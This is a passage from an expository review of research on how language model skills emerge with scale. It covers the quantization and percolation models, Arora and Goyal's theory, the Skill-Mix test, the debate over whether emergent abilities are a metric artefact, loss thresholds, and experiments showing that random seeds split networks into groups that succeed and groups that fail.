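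They also looked for the skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameter changes would improve the prediction of each. One group, for example, consisted of tokens that continued numbered sequences. Pythia's loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083, so group sizes should have fallen off with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is weak support, because the measurement is also compatible with −1.34, the value implied by the DeepMind formula that separates out the unpredictability of text. That formula has an exponent of 0.34, whereas the 0.083 describes the loss as a whole.

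### Skills that depend on other skills

In the quantization model, frequency alone sets the order of learning. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, drop this assumption. They define a quantum as a reusable computation that a network acquires at one moment and that each input either requires or does not. The time to acquire quantum $q$, for a network that already has the set $I$, is

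$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q},$$

where $p_q$ is the share of examples that need $q$, and $\kappa_q(I)$ is how hard $q$ is to learn given what the network already has. A network that can square numbers, for instance, has a shorter route to $x^8$. Some skills must come before others, but many pairs can come in either order.

When a network was trained on 64 separate sparse parity tasks, it tended to learn the more frequent ones earlier (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time), and the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the fall for a typical task. Other tasks each combined two parities. On one of these, the loss fell to half a bit when the network learned the first parity, stayed there for over 10,000 steps, and fell to nearly zero when it learned the second. Performance on a task that needs several skills can therefore improve in separate stages.

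Another of their experiments, which bears on abstraction, included combined tasks that built on the answer to a simpler task. A network could learn the simpler task first or go straight to the combined one. When the combined tasks were only slightly more common than the simpler ones, the simpler task came first in all 96 cases. When they were five times as common, the combined task came first in 73 of the 96. The frequencies of the tasks therefore affected the order of learning, even though the rules behind the data were the same. Learning the simpler task first doesn't prove that a network reused it for the combined task.

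### Arora and Goyal's theory of combined skills

Most text calls on several skills at once. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, represent this as a graph with skills on one side and short pieces of text on the other. A line joins a text to each skill a reader needs to understand it. They make three main assumptions:

- Each text needs $k$ skills, drawn at random from a long list.
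- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a network understands a text, and its errors on them closely track its excess loss, meaning the loss above the text's own unpredictability. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a network that can't decide who "they" are loses a bit that a human reader would not.
- Excess loss on new text falls with scale as the scaling laws describe.

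Competence on a skill is the share of texts needing it on which the network answers correctly. A low average error doesn't guarantee competence on most skills, because the errors could all fall on texts that need the same ones. The random lines limit how far this can happen, since any large set of texts will involve many different skills. Suppose the network fails on a fraction $\theta$ of texts. Arora and Goyal prove that all but a fraction $w$ of the skills have an error rate of at most $\beta\theta$ whenever

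$$k\theta\left[\beta w\log_2\beta + (1-\beta w)\log_2\frac{1-\beta w}{1-w}\right] > H(\theta),$$

where $H(\theta) = -\theta\log_2\theta-(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)$. If each text needs eight skills and the network fails on 5% of texts, then at least 80% of skills have an error rate of 17% or less, however the errors are arranged. If each text needed only two skills, the inequality would guarantee nothing of the kind, because the errors could be much more concentrated.

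To extend the result to combinations of skills, Arora and Goyal join the texts two at a time. Each joined text contains 16 skills, or eight random pairs, and the network fails on it if it fails on either half. This at most doubles the failure rate. If the excess loss has also halved, the failure rate returns to its original level, and the same inequality applies to pairs of skills. By the scaling laws, ten times the parameters and data roughly halves the excess loss, so each tenfold increase doubles the number of skills a network can combine equally well.

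In their example there are 10,000 skills, and a network trained on ten billion tokens is good at them individually. A network trained on ten trillion tokens, with parameters scaled to match, should be as good at most combinations of eight skills as the first network is at single skills. There are about $10^{32}$ ways to pick eight skills in order, so the larger network can't have seen most of them in training.

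The assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. If new text mostly consists of unseen combinations, then a network whose loss on new text keeps falling must be handling those combinations. The theory adds that this competence must be spread over most of them. It applies only to text like the training text, and it can't predict how fast loss falls within a specialised area such as mathematics. It also predicts gradual improvement, which Arora and Goyal call "slow emergence", so it is better at explaining why many skills improve together than why one appears suddenly.

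### The Skill-Mix test

Arora and Goyal's theory inspired the test in *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). The researchers listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and *modus ponens*, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. A chatbot had to illustrate $k$ random skills in a few sentences on a random topic. When $k$ was four, the researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes per answer. The table shows the share of combinations for which GPT-4, the main grader, gave full marks to the best of a chatbot's three attempts.

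| Chatbot | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4 probably combined skills in ways it had not seen in training. In a stricter version of the test, which left out common skills and gave no credit for any skill the answer named, it scored 12% with five skills and 8% with six. Yu and colleagues used the frequencies of skills and topics in RedPajama, a large open collection of training text, to estimate that the collection would contain at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones. So even if GPT-4 succeeded on every combination it had seen, over a third of its five-skill successes and nearly all of its six-skill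 ones used new combinations.

The six-skill result is much stronger than the five-skill result. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, and if that data were twice the size of RedPajama, the five-skill limit would rise to 14%, above GPT-4's score. The six-skill argument would hold even if the data were fifty times the size of RedPajama. Both estimates assume that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs of skills. GPT-4 also graded its own answers.

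Skill-Mix is good evidence that a language model in 2023 could combine familiar skills in new ways, but weaker evidence for Arora and Goyal's explanation. Larger LLaMA-2 models did better, as the theory predicts, but the test did not check whether performance improved with size at the predicted rate. All the chatbots had also gone through instruction tuning, so their ability to combine skills may not come entirely from next-token prediction.

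### Percolation

In the percolation account, an ability appears when separate pieces of knowledge link up. Suppose a training text describes men who walk, men who are stoic and lawyers who walk, but never a stoic lawyer. A network could infer that lawyers can be stoic, because lawyers and men both walk. If telephones are described only as ringing, nothing links them to stoicism. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, draw this as a graph with entities on one side, properties on the other, and a line joining each pair that appears in training.

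With few lines, the graph consists of small, separate clusters. Once the number of lines passes a threshold, one cluster quickly grows to include much of the graph, and the network can then infer many pairs it has never seen. For $|E|$ entities and $|K|$ properties joined at random, the threshold is about $\sqrt{|E||K|}$ lines. With 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

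The researchers trained a small transformer on an artificial language with ten classes of this size. It learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards it got much better at unscrambling sentences. It stayed poor at matching descriptions to entities until a later turning point, after which its score rose to 30–35%. Memorising the pairs in the training text could have given it 20% at most, so it had begun to infer new ones. Adding more descriptive properties delayed this last transition but not the earlier ones, as the percolation model predicts.

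However, the large cluster grows continuously from the threshold, so the theory predicts a sharp bend in the curve rather than a vertical jump. The classes in the artificial language also have no properties in common, whereas in English both lawyers and telephones can be old. One shared property would join the two clusters, and the simple graph would then wrongly imply that telephones can be stoic. A network learning from real text has to consider how strong the links are as well as whether they exist.

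*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies similar mathematics to links between skills. If a fraction $\gamma$ of skills belongs to the largest cluster, a network can combine the $m$ skills that a task needs with a probability of at least $\gamma^m$. For five skills, this lower bound rises from 3% when $\gamma$ is 0.5 to 59% when $\gamma$ is 0.9. A benchmark that mixes different kinds of tasks averages several such curves, so its score rises more smoothly.

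### Whether skills are really discrete

A skill can appear suddenly in a network's answers after building up gradually inside the network. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that networks slowly developed internal features that a task needed before abruptly mastering it.

Minniti and colleagues also tried to find discrete units in a transformer that turns numerals into English number names. They used 13 units, each of which either applied to a prediction or didn't, to describe how training had improved each prediction. These accounted for 45–53% of the variation, depending on the layer. A description using 13 components that could make graded and negative contributions accounted for 75–79%. Discrete units therefore captured a good part of what happened in training, but less accurately than graded ones. Minniti and colleagues have not tested their theory on natural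 language, and they say that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many half-learned routines.

The quantization model derives a power law for the loss by assuming that the frequencies of skills also follow a power law. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives it instead from how hard it is to cross the barriers between different solutions, and Minniti and colleagues derive it from the way specialised skills become more numerous but less often needed. Since these different assumptions all lead to a power law in the loss, observing one is not much evidence for any of them.

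### Predictions that could be checked

If the quantization model is right, researchers could forecast when an ability will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. In the model's simplest form, a skill that is needed half as often takes twice as much data to learn. The model also links the scaling exponents for parameters and data. The DeepMind formula's exponent of 0.34 for parameters implies 0.25 for data, which is fairly close to the fitted value of 0.28, but Michaud and colleagues found the exponents from other studies too scattered to settle whether this link holds. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually predicts slower improvement with training steps than is observed, and proposes a rival "Domino" model in which the exponents for steps and parameters are equal.

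Training several networks of the same size from different seeds would test more directly whether skills are discrete. If they are, then near the size at which a skill appears, some networks should have it and others should lack it. If all the networks have it partially, the skill isn't a single discrete unit. In Minniti and colleagues' version, teaching a prerequisite first should also speed up a later skill, even if the later skill is no more frequent.

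Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that a tenfold increase in parameters and data will double the number of skills a base model can combine at a given level of competence. It also predicts that, at equal loss, a model learns skills better from texts that require more of them at once. When they published the theory, they knew of no scaling study that had separated texts by the number of skills required.

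According to the percolation model, making the number of properties four times as large should double the number of pairs a network must see before it can infer new ones. Zhao gives a more general test for transitions of this kind, borrowed from physics. Near the critical value $\lambda_c$, the scores of large networks should approximately follow

$$A_s(\lambda) \approx F\big((\lambda-\lambda_c)\,s^{1/\nu}\big),$$

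with the same function $F$ and constant $\nu$ at every scale $s$. The transition should get steeper as networks grow, and the curves for different sizes should coincide once the horizontal axis is rescaled. If a jump comes only from pass-or-fail scoring, it should disappear when researchers plot the underlying score instead.

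## Benchmark scores as models grow

The theories of sudden learning were partly attempts to explain a pattern already seen in test scores. On many benchmarks, small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better, with little sign of progress at the sizes in between. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether the models themselves change abruptly or the scoring method makes it look that way.

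### The first lists of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected results from OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. To apply their definition of emergence, they plotted each test score against the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and looked for scores that stayed near random guessing up to some scale and then rose well above it. In most of the tests the models saw a few solved examples in the prompt but had no training on the task, so these results are mainly about base models. Three of the curves give an idea of the range:

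- **Arithmetic.** On a set of three-digit additions and subtractions and two-digit multiplications, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters and about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters and $10^{23}$ operations.
- **MMLU.** This benchmark has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.
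- **Word in Context.** Here a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models were at chance, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or its training on next-token prediction might be the reason. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and eight times GPT-3's computation, then scored above chance without a major change to either.

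The largest source of examples was BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Two of Wei's co-authors sorted 210 of its tasks by hand. They judged 67 to be emergent and 58 to improve smoothly. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 were too noisy or didn't fit any of these patterns. *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a later blog post by Wei, added 51 MMLU subjects and 19 other tasks and prompting methods. The total of 137 overstates the variety, because 44 of the MMLU subjects come from a single comparison between Chinchilla models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

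Jumps were not most common on reasoning tasks, which is evidence against the idea that they mark the arrival of reasoning. Tasks labelled as analogical reasoning had one of the highest shares of jumps, but so did tasks on word meanings, truthfulness and emotional understanding. Logical and causal reasoning tasks did not have an unusually high share, and mathematics tasks had relatively few jumps. On MMLU, scores improved most in the humanities and social sciences between the second-largest and largest models, and least in science and mathematics.

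The scale at which an ability appeared also depended on the model family. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although the PaLM model had used less computation. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or differences in architecture might explain this.

### How scoring can produce a jump

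Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps came from the choice of score. Suppose that the loss per token on a task falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, as $\ell(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is negative. The probability of getting a token right is then $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$, which also rises smoothly. If a test gives credit only when all $n$ tokens of an answer are right, and the errors are independent, the expected score is

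$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{\,n}.$$

A score that counts the wrong tokens would instead fall in a straight line with $p$, as $n(1-p)$. The difference is large for long answers:

| Chance that each token is right | Exact match, 4 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

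If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, and errors are independent, raising a model's per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 raises its score from about 0.1% to only 11%, so it still looks poor at the task. The much smaller improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the score from about 35% to 90%, which looks like a breakthrough.

One of the best-known jumps fits this pattern. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If the answer is treated as three independent digits, these correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Per tenfold increase in parameters, exact accuracy rose three times as fast between 13 and 175 billion parameters as between 6 and 13 billion, while accuracy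 per digit rose more slowly. This is only an illustration, because real digits aren't independent and a missed carry can spoil several of them. But it shows that the jump doesn't require any sudden change in how well the models handle digits.

A small test can make a weak ability look entirely absent. If a model gets one long answer in a thousand right, it will usually score zero on a test with a hundred questions. One of the emergent BIG-bench tasks, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions.

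Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which by then included instruction-tuned versions, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored answers of four or five digits by exact match, the largest model appeared to jump ahead. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. Using more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance, and that exact accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

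They then examined BIG-bench, whose tasks use 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled list, emergent abilities appeared under only four of these metrics, and over 92% of the cases came from two: exact string match, and multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because several of the 39 metrics are specialised, such as measures of gender bias, and we can't judge whether 92% is surprising without knowing what share of all tasks use the two common metrics.

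In their last experiment, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar results by requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. A jump in a score is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network's underlying ability changed suddenly.

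Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the reported emergent abilities may be artefacts, and say that language models might still have emergent abilities. Their argument does not establish whether $p$ improves because a network memorises more sums or because it gradually learns to carry. For someone who needs the right total, exact match is the appropriate score, so a sharp rise in it is a real change in what the model can be used for, even if the cause is gradual.

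### Jumps under other scores

Berti and colleagues argue that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis in the plots that Schaeffer and colleagues used to show smooth improvement in exact accuracy. On such an axis, a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% between the two largest models can look like part of a steady trend. This objection weakens the claim that nothing dramatic happened more than the claim that the rise was predictable, because a forecaster can extrapolate a straight line on any axis.

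Wei and colleagues had checked whether partial credit removed the jumps. For three BIG-bench tasks that require written answers, the jumps remained under every metric the benchmark provides, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare an answer's wording with a reference. But these metrics are not linear either. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated a version of ROUGE and found that it drops sharply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words. If each word were right independently with probability $p$, the BLEU score would be roughly $p^{2.5}$, which is also nonlinear, although much less so than exact match on a ten-token answer.

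Another reply is that some tasks are impossible below a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Larger models usually have more layers, so models could become able to solve such a task as they grow, and changing the metric would not let a shallower network solve it. This proves that real thresholds can exist, but not that the abilities on Wei's list are of this kind. The PaLM results suggest that for many of those abilities, size was not the only obstacle.

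### Thresholds in pretraining loss

The most direct challenge to the mirage argument comes from plotting benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or training compute. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested each model on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. When plotted against loss, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model that had trained for a long time scored about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

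Scores improved from the start on eight of the benchmarks, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on these four, with no sign of the later improvement.

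To test whether all-or-nothing scoring produced the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that the model gave to the right option. The threshold remained. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth across the options, so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, but only because the models became less overconfident. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 1.44 on average if it puts 97% on a random option, and 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. Before the threshold, the models' scores were no better than 0.75.

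Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, on which lower is better, and found that its jumps in performance disappeared. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities on tasks of this type, which would lower the Brier score even if the models were still guessing. A smooth score can therefore hide a sudden improvement, although a pass-or-fail score can also make gradual improvement look sudden.

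Du and colleagues found a bend after which scores rise gradually, not a vertical jump. This is close to the transition that the percolation model predicts. They redefine an ability as emergent if models with high loss lack it and models with low loss have it. Because loss falls with model size when the amount of data is fixed, a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size, which could explain Wei's curves. The figure of 2.2 has no general meaning, since loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens.

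Much smaller networks provide some evidence that abilities appear at particular levels of loss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) studied networks that had to resume a sequence seen earlier in their input. Larger networks learned this after fewer training examples, but almost all sizes learned each part of the skill at about the same loss. That loss differed from part to part, so the abilities did not all appear at once.

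Models that predict text about equally well can still differ in benchmark scores if their training data differ. In an experiment described by Berti and colleagues, Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training Llama 2 7B, an English-centred model, on Basque. They trained one copy only on Basque and another on Basque with 20% English. The two copies ended up almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but the copy trained with some English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only copy's scores never rose sharply. The Basque-only copy had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt within the first 2,000 steps.

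Berti and colleagues think this directly contradicts Du's thesis, but Du and colleagues claimed only that equal loss means equal ability when the training text is the same. Both results fit a narrower rule that loss is a good guide to which abilities a model has for a given training mixture. This is still only a correlation, because falling loss and new abilities could both be effects of something the network has learned, and we can't tell what that is from the loss.

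### Examples in the prompt and the demands of a test

Another explanation for many of the jumps is that models get better at using the examples in a prompt as they grow. Lu and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, models that had not gone through instruction tuning did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a task on Hindu mythology, which depends on memory, and one on the grammar of nonsense words, which depends on knowledge of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that the apparent emergence of reasoning was in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples, and that instruction tuning improves performance without adding reasoning.

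The conclusion simplifies Wei's list, since one general ability could account for dozens of separate jumps. But it doesn't settle whether next-token prediction produces abstraction, because in-context learning is also a product of that training. Inferring from four examples the rule that connects questions to answers is a kind of abstraction, at least when the rule is new. A base model's failure without examples is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have attempted the task.

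Berti and colleagues doubt that the result still holds, because later models such as OpenAI's o3 do far better on hard science and mathematics tests. But those models are post-trained, so their scores don't show that a base model could do these tasks without examples.

Developmental psychologists have a similar difficulty with young children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question, even if they have the ability being tested. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether such extra demands hinder weaker models more. They gave 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, each task in an easier and a harder format.

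In one comparison, a model either had to generate an answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. The tasks were number puzzles based on analogies, and trick questions such as "A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much is the coat?" (The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50.) In the other, the researchers either asked the model a question about language or read its probabilities directly. For example, they could ask which of two sentences was more grammatical, or check which one the model gave a higher probability.

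Models generally did better in the easier format, and the gap between formats tended to shrink as models grew. The trend was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage, but not for the trick questions, on which larger models often preferred the tempting wrong answer. The Pythia models did not follow the trend. Hu and Frank also tested saved copies of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, from ten points in its training. On analogies and word prediction, the ability appeared earlier in training when they used the easier format.

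A model can choose the right answer by guessing but can hardly ever generate it that way, so a very weak model will show a large gap between the two tasks even if it has no hidden ability. The word-prediction result doesn't have this problem. Asking a model which word is most likely to come next worked worse than reading its prediction directly, particularly for small models, even though models are trained to predict the next word.

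So some abilities that seem to appear only in large models may also exist in smaller models that can't show them in that format. This could apply to the threshold at a loss of 2.2, if models with a higher loss know some of the answers to exam questions but can't express them as a choice of letter. But Du and colleagues also used a similar multiple-choice format with examples for a reading test, and scores on it improved from the start. They think the exam questions are simply harder.

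### Forecasting scores

If jumps come only from the way researchers score answers, it should be possible to predict them by extrapolating the quantity that changes smoothly and converting the result into the benchmark score. Forecasts are therefore a practical test of this explanation. They also matter to developers who want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it.

The conversion is fairly easy for exact match, which depends mainly on the accuracy per token. It is harder for multiple-choice questions, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong answer 0.15. If a larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25, the right answer is twice as likely, but the model still gets the question wrong. If it gives them 0.20 and 0.19, it gets the question right. Forecasting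 accuracy therefore requires predicting the small difference between two probabilities that are both changing.

Wei and colleagues found that on three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together as LaMDA grew, and separated only at the scale where accuracy rose sharply. On all six BIG-bench tasks they examined, the loss on the correct answers was already falling while scores were still near chance. They could not find a way to use this earlier improvement to predict the scale at which scores would jump.

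Averaging questions of different difficulty can hide progress as well. Berti and colleagues report that Wu and Lo (2024) sorted MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hard questions got worse and then better, while performance on the easy ones improved, dipped, and improved again. The two trends cancelled out for a while, so the overall score stayed flat, then rose sharply when both turned upwards. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, which predicted the rise better than a single S-shaped curve. But they needed existing results to sort the questions, and it isn't clear how well the method would work on a new benchmark or on tasks with written answers.

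Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned smaller models on a task to forecast when larger models' scores would jump. Others first predict the loss from the planned amount of computation, then predict the score from the loss. The first step is more reliable. The second works well on tasks that improve steadily, but on a task like MMLU in Du's experiment, every model with a loss above the threshold scores at chance, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The probability of the right answer didn't predict the jump either. This is the best evidence that some abilities are unpredictable as well as sharp, at least from the usual measurements.

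*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study led by Lourie, which found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On the others, performance can jump, get worse with scale, or get worse and then recover. Careful choice of metric helps with some of these cases but not all. Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic about the loss itself. They cite evidence that models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture and training settings. This agrees with what Du and colleagues found.

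Experiments by Lourie and colleagues point to limited hyperparameter tuning as a source of error in older scaling curves. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how far each update moves the parameters. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. They found an accurate scaling law when they tried 256 combinations of settings at each size, but could not find a reliable one with only 4 or 16. Small models were much more sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

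This could make an ability look more dependent on size than it is, because a badly tuned small model performs worse than a model of its size can. These experiments don't show how much this affected Wei's curves, which involved scores instead of loss and models hundreds of times larger. Lourie and colleagues also warn that extrapolation magnifies small errors, so they use small models mainly to compare designs rather than to make exact forecasts.

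### Aggregate trends and sparse curves

Forecasts of general progress can be much smoother than forecasts of single tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. A steady trend in the time horizon, like one in the average loss, can hide jumps on individual tasks.

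The trend also follows calendar time instead of scale. Between one model and the next, developers may change the size, the data, the post-training and the software that lets the model use tools. The trend is useful for predicting what AI systems will do next year, but it can't show how much of the improvement comes from lower pretraining loss.

Surveys of many models have a similar limitation. Sun and Wang (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues, analysed public leaderboard scores for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. This is good evidence that abrupt jumps are not typical of benchmark scores across the whole population of models. But the models came from many families, and some had been post-trained. If each family improved sharply at a different size, the average score would still rise gradually.

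Curves for a single model family don't have this problem, but they have very few points. In Wei's data, computation increases by a factor of 14 between the two largest GPT-3 models, 43 for Gopher and 66 for Chinchilla. A score that rose steadily across such a gap would look the same on the graph as one that jumped in the middle of it.

Each point is also a single training run. If the second-largest model fails and the largest succeeds, the cause might be size, better tuning or a luckier random seed. Berti and colleagues cite experiments in which some runs succeeded and others failed at the same model size. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to train many models at closely spaced sizes and repeat each run, which is affordable only for networks far smaller than the ones on Wei's list.

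## Training experiments on when skills appear

Several groups have trained the same network many times to measure how much the results depend on the seed, the number that fixes a run's random starting weights and data order. Others have followed individual skills through training to find out what changes inside a network when it learns one.

### Hundreds of seeds at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add long numbers. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so a network could pass only if its procedure worked on longer sums than it had seen. The networks wrote their answers from the units digit backwards and had markers to help them line up the digits. At each network size, the researchers trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seeds. They also trained 250 networks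 per size to count, using sequences of up to 30 numbers, and tested them on sequences of 60.

At many sizes, most networks handled the longer sums either well or hardly at all. As the networks got wider or deeper, the share that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of the successful ones. But the most common result switched from failure to success between one size and the next.

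For example, suppose the chance that a network succeeds at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and that a successful network scores 90% and a failed one zero. The average score across many networks at each size would rise in equal steps from 9% to 81%. But a researcher who trains one network at each size has a 57% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes after it, so the score would appear to jump at a threshold. That threshold could fall between any two neighboring sizes. In most other cases, the ability would seem to appear and then vanish again at a larger size. In Zhao and colleagues' counting networks, with the same data and settings, seed 93 gave a sharp jump and seed 205 gave nearly a straight line.

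Each skill also required a minimum network size. Counting networks with one layer were almost perfect at familiar lengths but never generalised to longer sequences, however wide they were. In the addition task, highly successful networks appeared abruptly at three layers. Most runs at that size still failed, so someone who trained only one network per size would probably place the threshold too high.

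These results challenge both sides of the dispute over metrics. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups of networks when they used a continuous score, which averaged each network's loss on the token it predicted worst in each answer. This suggests that the jumps don't come only from pass-or-fail scoring. The results also show that the size at which one run improves abruptly need not be the size at which the skill becomes learnable. Forecasting a skill requires estimating both the chance that a run will succeed and how well a successful run will do.

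The split fits the quantization model's prediction that, near the size where a skill appears, some networks will have it and others won't. The split can also explain why larger models sometimes do worse. Over one range of widths, the average counting score fell as the networks grew because fewer of them succeeded, even though the successful ones kept improving.

### Exam answers and grammar

For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues partly retrained Qwen2.5, a family of open base models, because training dozens of large language models from scratch would be very expensive. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. They did this 80 times with the 0.5-billion-parameter version.

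When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the models scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer with a valid letter. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above. Above 20%, all of them reached roughly the guessing level or better. Models with 1.5 billion parameters already did so at 10%. The smaller models' losses on the exam answers also formed separate groups, but their training losses formed a single smooth peak, so the split was not visible in the overall loss. However, most of each network kept its original weights, and the groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a model first acquires knowledge or reasoning.

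A grammar experiment bears more directly on abstraction. An English speaker turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network could instead learn to move the first auxiliary, producing "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The researchers trained small transformers on questions that fit both rules and on sentences the networks only had to copy. Some of the copied sentences had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, which encourages a network to learn the correct rule.

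When 90% of the copied sentences were of this kind, networks with three layers scored around 70% on questions that distinguish the rules, so they applied neither consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the shortcut. A few still learned the shortcut when all the copied sentences favoured the correct rule. Both rules answer the training questions perfectly, so here the random seed, not the loss on those questions, determined whether a network learned the abstraction. A large collection of real English would contain questions on which this shortcut fails, but it can't contain a decisive example for every rule.

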